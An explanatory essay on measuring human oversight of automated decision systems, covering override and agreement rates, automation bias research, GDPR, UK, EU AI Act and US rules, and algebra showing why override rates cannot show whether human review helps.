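# Human Engagement Rates as a Safety Metric for Automated Decision Systems

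## What human involvement means and how it is counted

An automated decision system is software that makes or recommends a decision about a person, a case or an action. Employment offices, hospitals and immigration authorities use such systems, and many laws and company policies require a person to take part in the process, which is usually called human oversight. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task, in which people monitor the system and intervene when needed. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. Organisations mostly report how much people did, which is easier to measure, such as how many cases they reviewed, how often they changed the result and how long they took. "Engagement rate" covers all such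 counts. Whether these counts track safer or more accurate decisions is a separate question, as the example of a Polish job centre shows.

From 2014, Poland's public employment service sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which decided what help each person could apply for. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, describes how software assigned the profiles by scoring the answers to 24 questions. Eight answers, such as age and length of unemployment, came from existing records. A counsellor supplied the rest by interviewing the person and matching what they said to a fixed list of options. About a third of people received the third profile, which excluded them from most programmes. The counsellor could change the profile but had to type a justification, and the screen displayed a reminder that the system recorded every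 change.

A counsellor who changes the profile overrides the system. The override rate is the share of reviewed decisions in which the person departs from the system's output, and here it was 0.58%. Yet 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once. Both figures describe the same behaviour, but a ministry that wanted to show that its staff used their own judgement would quote the 49.3%. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that overrides were rare because staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and also feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a change. In 2014 the average counsellor was responsible for 234 unemployed people.

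In many offices this was probably nominal involvement, meaning that a person was formally part of the decision but had little real influence on it. But Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska also found a good deal of influence that was not logged. The list of 22 obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so some counsellors ticked "too much competition" instead. Another strategy was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the automated score. In the first case, the counsellor influenced the result before the software produced it, so the record shows only agreement. The 0.58% figure also does not measure how many profiles were wrong, because either a very accurate tool or a poor tool that nobody checked could have produced it.

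### Approving, monitoring and hearing appeals

The Polish counsellor had to confirm each decision, an arrangement most writers call having a human "in the loop". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the three usual roles. A person in the loop approves every decision. A person "on the loop" watches the system run and steps in on exceptions, like an operator in a control room. A person "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance but does not handle individual cases.

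Someone who only handles appeals fits none of these descriptions. They see a case after the decision, and only if the person affected contests it, which unemployed people in Poland could not do because there was no appeal procedure. A low number of appeals does not necessarily mean few errors. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that people may not appeal because they do not know the procedure or fear that it will count against them. It recommends checking how accessible appeals are, how long they take, how often they lead to a correction, and whether a different judge re-examines the case.

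These labels describe where the person is in the process, but not how much the person can do there. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the confusion to the loop metaphor. In robotics, a control loop runs from sensors to a controller to the machine's moving parts, and a human in that loop can change what the machine does. But someone whose colleague keeps them "in the loop" only receives information. A company can therefore truthfully say it has a human in the loop even if that person is only kept informed and controls nothing.

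*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) offers a sharper test, borrowed from the theory of computation. It classifies arrangements by the points at which a different human answer could lead to a different output. In trivial monitoring, the person can only let the process finish or stop it. In the paper's example, a route planner presents one route to accept or reject. In endpoint action, the machine does its work and then gives the person one real choice, which determines the output, as when the planner presents several routes to choose from. In involved interaction, human and machine pass the problem back and forth, with several real choices along the way, as when the driver and the planner work out the journey together. An official who may only accept or reject a single recommendation is therefore doing trivial monitoring, even though this power sounds like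 a strong form of control. Chiodo and colleagues grant that the power to stop can still be a crucial safety role, but it does not let the person supply a better answer.

Case-level counts also miss some oversight. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting the AI-generated report on one patient, from systemic oversight, such as a developer noticing over many cases that the model is drifting and retraining it. They add a compliance layer, where officers enforce rules and contracts. The developer may well prevent more errors than the radiologist, but an override log doesn't record the developer's work.

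### What the logs record

Five measures account for most of what organisations report. Each rests on a fairly thin physical trace.

| Measure | What it counts | What the system logs | What the log leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases reviewed | Cases a person opened or signed off, out of all cases the system handled | An opened file or an "approve" click, with a name and a time | Whether the person read anything |
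| Override rate | Reviewed decisions in which the person departed from the output | A final decision that differs from the recommendation, sometimes with a typed reason | Whether the change was right; influence on the inputs |
| Agreement rate | Reviewed decisions that match the output (100% minus the override rate) | A confirming click, or simply no change | Whether the person agreed after checking or without checking |
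| Review time | Time spent on a case | Two time stamps | Where attention went in between |
| Intervention rate | Takeovers or stops per mile, session or task | A switch to manual, a brake, a stop command | Moments when the person should have acted and did not |

Whether review time is good evidence of care depends on which activities it includes. Polish interviews averaged 5.2 minutes in December 2014, or about 20 seconds per question. Interviewers spent this time asking questions and entering answers, so the average doesn't measure how long anyone considered whether the resulting profile made sense.

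Software design can also skew the numbers. The UK Home Office uses a tool called IPIC (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases) to recommend people for immigration decisions or enforcement action. According to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, which draws on documents the campaign group obtained through freedom of information requests, officials must explain a rejection but not an acceptance, and have longer to revise a rejection. The immigration-law site EIN, relaying the Guardian's reporting, adds that acceptance takes a single click. The data protection regulator, the ICO, quotes the Home Office as saying that staff consider every recommendation and that there are no targets for accepting or rejecting. Both accounts can be true. The documents show that rejecting takes more work, but not how many rejections the extra work prevents. Still, an agreement rate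 from such a system partly measures the extra work of disagreeing, and the Polish researchers likewise cite the written justification as one reason counsellors left profiles unchanged.

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* lists rejection and correction rates among the things an auditor should check, but warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight, so auditors also need to read individual cases.

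Judging the reviewer requires knowing the right answer, which none of these logs contains. The catch rate can then be calculated as the share of the system's wrong decisions that the reviewer corrects, and the false override rate as the share of its right decisions that the reviewer wrongly changes. Override precision is the share of all overrides that turn a wrong decision into a right one. In ordinary work, organisations often learn the right answer late or never. They can instead place known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real cases to test whether the reviewer notices them.

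### Automation bias and where the idea comes from

Doubts about human monitors long predate AI and came from power plants and cockpits. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) recounts that the staff took the actions that uncovered the reactor core, but they were responding to mechanical failures and an instrument that showed a valve as closed when it was open. No instrument showed whether water covered the core. The industry came to see the interaction between people and machines as the source of the accident. The staff would have appeared highly engaged in an intervention log.

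Four years later the psychologist Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why this kind of trouble was to be expected. Designers automate a process because they regard the operator as unreliable, then leave the operator to do whatever they could not automate and to watch the machine. She argued that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Manual skill also decays without use, so a formerly expert operator takes over as a beginner, just when something unusual has gone wrong. An operator needs time to work out what the plant is doing, and manual operators used to come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to do this. Finally, Bainbridge called the monitoring "an impossible task" when the computer decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account,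 because the person cannot check its decisions in real time and can only ask whether they look acceptable.

In her paper, Bainbridge argued from earlier studies and plant experience and reported no experiment of her own, but two of her remarks bear on engagement rates. Making operators keep a written log was an old way to get them to pay attention, but she pointed out that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are." She also described an automated plant where management had to be present during the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. The intervention rate there would have depended on whether management was present as much as on what the machine did. Bainbridge attributed such behaviour to the boredom of a responsible job that gives people no chance to keep up their skills.

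The term "automation bias" comes from aviation research. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on work with the psychologist Kathleen Mosier, divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. An omission error happens when a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. A commission error happens when a person follows the aid's instruction without checking it, or despite available information that contradicts it. A counsellor who confirms the third profile for somebody plainly ready to work makes a commission error. The term has since spread to AI generally. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses it for the tendency to over-rely on an automated system, and treats it as eroding a user's control.

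Skitka's first experiment shows both errors. Eighty students worked through a simulated flight task with 100 events to respond to, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. One group had only the instruments. The other also had an aid that announced events and told them what to do, and they knew that the aid could fail while the instruments were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, against 0.18 for students without it. The aid gave wrong instructions on six other events, and students followed 3.92 of those instructions on average. The students did not overestimate the aid's reliability. They guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%. So a reviewer who honestly reports distrusting a system may still rely on it too much.

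Complacency, which is closely related to automation bias, means watching a system less carefully because it has worked well for a long time. Bainbridge had already predicted this of plant operators. Complacency concerns where attention goes, whereas automation bias concerns the decision that follows, and either can occur without the other. Skitka raises the possibility that people look at the contradicting gauge and then discount it in favour of the aid. If so, forcing a reviewer to open every file would not help much.

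People can also trust a system too little. Algorithm aversion is the rejection of a system's advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgment. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake, even when they have watched the algorithm outperform the human. A reviewer with this aversion overrides the system often. Algorithm aversion also complicates the use of seeded errors, since Bainbridge warned that artificially raising the rate of computer failure would destroy the operator's trust.

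### The choice of comparison

Claims that human involvement "improves outcomes" usually omit the baseline. A person and a system together may do better than the person alone, which is augmentation, or better than the system alone. The result is synergy only if they do better than either would alone.

Skitka's experiment can illustrate all three. Students with the aid got 88.67 of the 100 events right, and students without it 83.68, so the aid helped despite the errors it induced. Skitka did not test the aid by itself, but it was right on 88 events, so a student who did exactly what it prompted and nothing more would have got 88. Human judgement therefore added about two-thirds of one event in a hundred. Students got right between five and six of the twelve events on which the aid failed, but got wrong about five of those on which it was right. The result favours giving pilots the aid, but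 gives almost no support for requiring a human check on it.

The right comparison therefore depends on the decision being made. An employment office that already has counsellors and is thinking of buying software should compare counsellors using the software with counsellors alone. For a rule that requires a person to review what a system does, the relevant baseline is the system without the reviewer. People often cite comparisons with the person alone to judge such rules, but those results can't show whether adding the reviewer helps. Even augmentation is not guaranteed. Bainbridge mentions a study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because the operator still made the decisions and had the extra work of checking the computer.

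Averages can hide one benefit of human oversight. Gaube and colleagues distinguish oversight by handover, where a human takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence, from oversight that works by detecting errors or achieving synergy. A person who is worse than the system on ordinary cases could still be worth having for a rare breakdown, provided they can take over, which Bainbridge doubted.

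### Reasons for involvement other than accuracy

Some reasons for wanting a person in the process have little to do with error rates. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a human in the loop may play. The person may correct mistakes, provide resilience when a system breaks down, justify a decision to the one affected, protect that person's dignity by treating them as more than a data record, or be accountable for the result. A human can also deliberately slow a process down, help people deal with the system, or keep a job that would otherwise disappear. The remaining role is the "stand-in", whose presence serves as proof that somebody has done something about the risks.

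A claim about dignity can't be refuted by measuring accuracy. If people have a right to a hearing before they lose a benefit, an official who listens and explains does something valuable even when the decision stays the same. Accountability is a more mixed reason for involving a human, because that person may absorb the blame for a machine's failure and so allow a faulty system to stay in use. Chiodo and colleagues adopt the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position.

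These other purposes need their own evidence, and a count of reviews is no better as evidence for them than it is for accuracy. The Polish ministry advised counsellors to hide the questionnaire and its answer options from the people they interviewed because it feared that applicants would game the score. One man told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that he did not know which profile he had and had not realised that profiles existed. The record would still show an interview with a counsellor and a profile that the counsellor had confirmed.

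## What laws require and what they accept as evidence

A Polish counsellor who confirmed the profile on the screen left a record of human involvement. Whether that record satisfies the law depends on the legal role of human review. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by LOTI, a London public-sector technology body, and the law firm Shoosmiths, distinguishes two such roles in the UK. Review can determine whether a decision is "solely automated" and therefore subject to a separate set of rules. It can also be an organisation's duty under data protection law. In the first role, an organisation can escape obligations by pointing to a reviewer, so the legal definition of involvement matters a great deal.

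### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

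Article 22 of the GDPR does not define how much a human must do before a decision stops being solely automated. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, consider the required level of involvement unclear and think it is almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a human really made a decision. Guidelines that European data protection authorities finalised in 2018 are somewhat more specific. Under them, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The organisation should record in its impact assessment how much a human is involved and at what stage. This record describes a procedure and need not include error rates.

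The EU Court of Justice made the test stricter in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay, and banks use these scores to decide on loans. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. As Laux and Ruschemeier read the judgment, this holds even if someone at the bank has formal and substantive power to decide otherwise. An employee's signature on every refusal therefore doesn't change this if the score in practice determines who is refused. A very high agreement rate becomes possible evidence that the software makes the decisions, though a bank might present it as a sign that the software works well. The evidence is weak because an accurate score could produce the same rate, as with the Polish profiles.

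Regulators have an easier case when no human reviewed the decisions. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million over its deactivation of drivers' accounts. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) describes a system that could suspend drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and could deactivate them permanently if their ratings stayed low. According to Rijo's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), no human reviewed these decisions between 2018 and 2022. Uber has appealed. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human should have reviewed the decisions first. It is harder to determine how thorough such a review must be, and the UK has gone further towards answering that question.

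### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* rewrote Article 22. Under the new rules, which have applied in full since 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can issue regulations specifying that particular arrangements do or do not count as meaningful involvement.

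The Act also made automated decisions easier to justify. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the regulator's summary of the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards." An organisation that makes a significant decision entirely by machine must tell the person about it, let them make representations, provide human intervention if they want it and let them contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

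The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* turns the statutory phrase into a practical test. The person must be able to have real influence on the decision before it takes effect, with the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. Someone who applies the system's result without considering whether it was appropriate does not meet the test. The same Act requires much less of the intelligence services. Their decisions are not "entirely automated" if the process includes an opportunity for a human to accept, reject or influence the decision. An official who has an override button but never looks at a case would meet this requirement, though not the ICO's test.

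To examine how its test works in recruitment, the ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Most employers thought their tools only supported decisions. As evidence, they generally cited a requirement that hiring managers review the scores, usually on a dashboard, and select candidates by hand. This did not persuade the ICO, because employers could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on scores when there were many applications. In the ICO's case study, a manager is trained to review every candidate but in practice concentrates on the "green" ones, may look at some "amber" ones and only glances at the "red" ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated even though a human made each one.

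So the ICO judges decisions one at a time, and a single hiring round may contain both kinds. The usual counts would not show this. The employer in the case study could report that a manager had handled 100% of applications, and its average review time would combine careful reading of applications rated green with glances at those rated red. Applications that the tool wrongly scored low would get the least attention.

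Employers cannot rely on the specialists who configured the tool to provide the human involvement, because they do this work long before anyone applies and cannot change a particular result. The ICO's example of sufficient involvement is a recruiter who reviews all the scores, profiles and answers, can also consult CVs, and then decides on each candidate. The example includes no test of whether the recruiter chooses better than the tool would have.

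Some of the detail may still change, because the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) is draft guidance that went out for consultation in March. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming on 13 November. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making* (2026) says the ICO must also write a statutory code of practice.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

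The EU's AI Act instead applies product safety rules to "high-risk" systems, including many used in education, asylum and access to public services. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated text as of July 2026, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, stop the system safely, and "remain aware" of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exemptions for police and border authorities.

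Nearly all of these are abilities, and a provider could document them with an interface, a manual and a working stop button. Article 26 also requires the deployer, the organisation using the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Training certificates and job descriptions would provide much of the evidence for that.

To Laux and Ruschemeier's knowledge, the AI Act is the first EU law to explicitly name a cognitive bias, and the legislative history does not explain why automation bias is the only one it names. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat a warning in the instructions as enough to meet the Act's duty on automation bias. The duty falls on the provider, but the deployer controls several causes of the bias, such as workload and the working environment, so Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share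 the duty.

They also argue that a provider worried about automation bias might encourage overseers to correct too much, for example by displaying doubts about the output. The provider would look compliant, while the deployer and the people concerned would be harmed by the wrongly rejected outputs. Override rates would rise, and Article 14 contains no warning to overseers about algorithm aversion.

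Proving that automation bias occurred is even harder. A single decision is rarely enough evidence, and re-running the oversight process as an experiment would probably cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what the overseers had learned about the bias and check time stamps for signs of inattention. The experts would still need to know the right answer. For example, a provider might define fair hiring as inviting women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. If ten men and ten women apply and the employer invites four men and three women, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the tool has failed the provider's standard. Yet the employer may consider the selection fair, and EU discrimination law is not tied to that threshold. Nobody can calculate a catch rate without agreement on which outputs were wrong.

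Their reading of Article 14 nevertheless comes closest to requiring evidence about results. They argue that because the article requires oversight to be effective, a provider that never checks whether its awareness measures work has not complied. This interpretation is plausible, but the text does not specify such a check, and the EU has postponed the obligation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the Act's list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems on the market before the relevant date fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

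The delay was partly because technical standards were late. A system that conforms to the official standards is presumed to comply, so the standards will probably shape what providers offer as proof. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), in a version updated in October 2026, records two missed deadlines and only one published standard, on quality management. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI. They suggest that testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias could be the "gold standard", but they doubt that legislators would require anything so costly. They also argue that complying with the AI Act would not establish compliance with the GDPR. The score could still determine the outcome even if a person were trained, warned and given a stop button.

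### California and New York: when a reviewer takes a tool out of scope

California's privacy regulator adopted rules on automated decision-making technology in 2025, and businesses already using it must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules apply when technology replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making in significant decisions, such as those on loans, housing and jobs. Technology does this when the business uses its output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. A business could support a claim of human involvement with training records, case notes and a written description of the reviewer's powers.

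If the person meets all three conditions, the rules do not cover the technology, and the business need not give the notice, opt-out or explanation they would otherwise require. A business that remains covered can often avoid offering an opt-out by letting people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. For some hiring decisions, it can also avoid offering one if the tool works for the business's purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The California rules therefore include a performance condition for the software, but none of the four sets of rules explicitly requires an organisation to show that adding a person makes decisions more accurate or less harmful.

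Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly independent bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates. But the city's implementing rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement. Human involvement can therefore exempt an employer from the audit, if its managers treat the score as only one consideration among several.

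Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. An employer without a published audit might be breaking the law, but it might also use no such tool or have concluded that its managers' discretion kept the tool outside the law. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool and do not have to publish their reasons. The investigators therefore could not tell how many employers had broken the law. Outsiders' inability to check compliance is a serious defect in a law meant to inform job seekers.

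The ICO describes a similar choice for UK employers, who can either review every candidate properly or automate the decision and provide the safeguards. Both options are defensible, but the cheapest course is to have a manager click through the rejections and treat the whole process as human. A candidate whom the tool wrongly scored "red" then gets no real review before the decision and may never learn of a right to request one afterwards.

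The AI Act contains a narrower version of the same incentive. Laux and Ruschemeier point to an exception from the high-risk category for certain systems "not meant to replace or influence" a completed human assessment "without proper human review". Providers assess for themselves whether their systems qualify, and the Act sets no standard for what the human reviewer must do. A provider whose system qualifies has no duty under Article 14 to address automation bias, even though a system that only supports a decision can cause it.

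### The EDPS's list of mistaken assumptions

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has suggested a rule of thumb that would weaken this incentive. Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the decision is automated and supervise the system accordingly. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), where the EDPS makes this suggestion, defines effective oversight as involvement with a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. That definition is closer to an outcome standard than anything in the statutes, but the document expressly offers no legal interpretation and is not binding.

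| Assumption | Why the EDPS doubts it |
|---|---|
| The system will operate only in the conditions its designers expected | Real settings vary; road markings, for instance, may be missing or damaged |
| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | It may have no mechanism for doing so, even when its uncertainty is high |
| Automation does not influence human judgement | Recommendations shape which options people consider |
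| A system under human supervision makes no automated decisions | Accepting an output because a machine produced it amounts to automation |
| Operators have the authority to decide | They may fear the consequences of an override or feel unqualified to disagree |
| People and machines work better together | The pair can combine human slowness and bias with machine inflexibility |
| Operators have the means to override | Interfaces may give poor information or awkward controls |
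| Transparency and explanations improve oversight | A neat explanation can increase trust in a wrong output |
| Oversight can make up for a system's faults | Errors can be subtle, and a human backstop can discourage proper testing |
| Operators know what to do | Many organisations never specify when to step in |
| Operators are able to do it | They may be distracted or unready when a sudden handover comes |
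| Operators have suitable intentions | Targets and the employer's interests can work against the people affected |

The evidence for these objections is uneven. On explanations, the EDPS cites a controlled experiment with 220 clinicians, who chose antidepressants less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. On intentions, it cites Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover welfare overpayments in which targets favoured the number of debt notices over their accuracy. The experiment isolates a cause, while Robodebt shows that a failure of this kind can happen on a large scale, but not how common such failures are. The list works well as a set of questions for an organisation to answer before it relies on a reviewer, but much less well as an estimate of how often reviewers fail.

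### Green's critique and the reply

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of algorithms in government. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require officials to keep their discretion, and some require human input to be "meaningful". Green argues that all three approaches assume people can reliably notice bad outputs, but the research he reviewed suggests that most cannot.

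He also argues that the policies do harm. A promise that a human will catch the errors lets an agency adopt a tool that it would otherwise struggle to defend. The tool keeps its faults, and the official who handled the case becomes a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for the managers who chose the tool and the company that built it. This argument depends heavily on his empirical claim, because if reviewers did catch most of the errors, the promise would be true and the agency would deserve the trust it gained. The dispute is therefore largely about how well reviewers perform, which none of the compliance records above would show.

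Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that people can oversee it in the way the agency proposes. The agency could adopt the tool only if its case were approved through a democratic public review. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this "institutional oversight" a promising approach for the AI Act. An agency might have to report a catch rate and a false override rate from a trial, instead of the training certificate and log it could offer today.

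Defenders of mandatory review can reply that it also serves accountability and the right to a hearing, whether or not it improves accuracy. Laux and Ruschemeier add that rulings in legal proceedings can't be checked against an independent answer, so one legal procedure can be assessed only through another. An accuracy trial would have little to measure there. They also suggest that the AI Act's focus on automation bias may reflect a choice to tolerate some human error in order to keep decisions in human hands. A legislature could make that choice knowingly, and a lower error rate for the machine would not prove the choice wrong.

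I think the reply succeeds for hearings and appeals, where the person affected can speak and somebody has to answer. It is much weaker for the manager glancing at "red" applications, because the rejected candidate never speaks to that manager or learns who it was. Green's burden of proof could also cover these other purposes. An agency that defends review as a matter of rights could show how many people asked for a human, how long they waited and whether they received reasons that addressed what they had said.

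## Theory: why an override rate cannot show whether review helps

An agency asked for the kind of proof Green wants might offer its override rate, which is much easier to collect than a catch rate and a false override rate. Simple algebra shows why the override rate cannot replace those two measures.

Suppose a system answers yes or no, and a reviewer either lets each answer stand or reverses it. Reversing a wrong answer makes it right, and reversing a right answer makes it wrong. Let e be the system's error rate, c the reviewer's catch rate and f the false override rate. The reviewer reverses a share c of the wrong answers and a share f of the right ones, so the override rate r is:

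r = ec + (1 − e)f

The errors that remain are the wrong answers the reviewer missed and the right answers the reviewer spoiled:

error rate after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Without a reviewer, the error rate would be e. Review therefore helps only if ec is larger than (1 − e)f, meaning that the reviewer corrects more answers than they spoil. The benefit of review is the difference between these two quantities, which cannot be calculated from the override rate alone because that rate is their sum.

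Override precision, p, supplies what is missing. Corrections make up a share p of all overrides and spoiled answers make up the rest, so:

error rate after review = e − r(2p − 1)

Overriding more cases at the same precision p reduces errors if p is above one half and increases them if p is below one half. If p is exactly one half, the error rate is the same whether the reviewer overrides a tenth of all cases or none.

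Reviewers with the same override rate can have opposite effects on the number of errors. Suppose a system gets 500 of 10,000 decisions wrong, and two reviewers separately check all 10,000 and each override 395, or 3.95%. Reviewer A corrects 300 errors and spoils 95 right answers, which leaves 295 errors. Reviewer B corrects 100 errors and spoils 295 right answers, which leaves 695, so the agency would do better without B.

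*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) reanalyses two experiments in which clinicians judged a case, saw the output of a simulated AI system and then made a final decision. In one, 21 medical professionals read electrocardiograms (ECGs). In the other, clinicians rated the activity of ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, from endoscopy recordings. The two groups had almost identical override rates, if an override is any final decision that differed from the AI's output. However, the ECG readers made more errors than the AI alone, while the colitis raters made fewer.

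| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | ECG study | Colitis study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 10,000 | 10,000 | 840 | 4,336 |
| System's error rate | 5.0% | 5.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| Catch rate | 60% | 20% | 29% | 63% |
| False override rate | 1.0% | 3.1% | 17% | 10% |
| **Override rate** | **3.95%** | **3.95%** | **20.7%** | **20.9%** |
| Override precision | 76% | 25% | 41% | 60% |
| Error rate after review | 2.95% | 6.95% | 33.6% | 15.8% |

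The tasks and the clinicians differed, so the comparison cannot show why one group did better. But a regulator with only the override rates would have seen no difference between the groups.

### When some errors cost more than others

So far every error has counted the same. Now let M be the harm from leaving a wrong answer in place and S the harm from changing a right one to a wrong one. If we ignore the reviewer's time, review helps only if ecM is larger than (1 − e)fS. Equivalently, precision p must be larger than S/(S + M).

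If a missed error is ten times as harmful as a spoiled answer, the threshold falls from one half to one in eleven, or about 9%. Reviewer B then does more good than harm, because the 100 corrections outweigh the 295 spoiled answers by more than three to one. If a spoiled answer is ten times as harmful as a missed error, the threshold rises to 91% and even reviewer A does more harm than good. Low precision therefore doesn't prove that review is bad. Somebody has to decide how harmful each kind of error is, which can't be determined from the log.

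The harm from a wrong override also depends on which decision the reviewer overturns. Wrongly overturning a refusal of benefits gives money to an ineligible person, while wrongly overturning an approval leaves an eligible person without it. An agency that thinks the second mistake is much worse should accept low precision when reviewers overturn refusals and demand high precision when they overturn approvals, but a single override rate counts both kinds of override together.

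### Telling errors apart and being willing to act

The catch rate and the false override rate tend to move together, because a reviewer who becomes quicker to object will usually catch more errors and spoil more right answers. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose analysing this with signal detection theory, which separates two things. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones. Response bias is how readily they report an error, given the evidence they see. The usual measure of sensitivity, written d′, is:

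d′ = z(c) − z(f)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A reviewer who can't tell right outputs from wrong ones scores zero. Reviewer A scores about 2.6 and reviewer B about 1.0.

Now suppose that A's managers want more engagement and A responds by objecting on weaker evidence, with no change in sensitivity. If the false override rate rises to 5%, the catch rate under the standard model is about 83%. A now overrides 8.9% of decisions, more than twice as many as before. But A also changes 475 right answers to wrong ones, and about 560 errors remain, compared with 500 for the system alone. Pressure to override more has made a useful reviewer harmful, even though both the override rate and the catch rate have risen.

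*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which proposes a way to test how well people work with AI, gives the standard formula for how much evidence a reviewer should have before overriding an output. If overriding a right output is as bad as accepting a wrong one, the threshold is the ratio of right outputs to wrong ones. At a 5% error rate that ratio is 19, so the reviewer should override only if what they see is at least 19 times as likely if the output is wrong as if it is right. If one mistake is worse than the other, the threshold rises or falls in proportion. The paper also warns that a test that scores only the errors people catch will reward suspicion, so its own test includes true but surprising statements alongside false ones.

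The same reasoning applies to a person who judges the case itself with the system's answer in view. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) shows that the best strategy uses two thresholds, a lower one for confirming a danger the system has flagged and a higher one for declaring a danger it has not. Some agreement is therefore a sensible response to a good system. But a recommendation can also move the threshold without improving accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), people who received recommendations had about the same overall accuracy as people under other designs, but they needed less evidence to accept a match.

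Low sensitivity seems to be the more persistent problem. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 41,000 decisions from ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with a person's first judgement, people switched to its answer only 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own answer 80% of the time if it was wrong. Disagreements in which the AI was right made up 21% of all cases, compared with 13% for those in which it was wrong. These figures give an override precision of roughly 43%, even though people resisted most of the bad advice.

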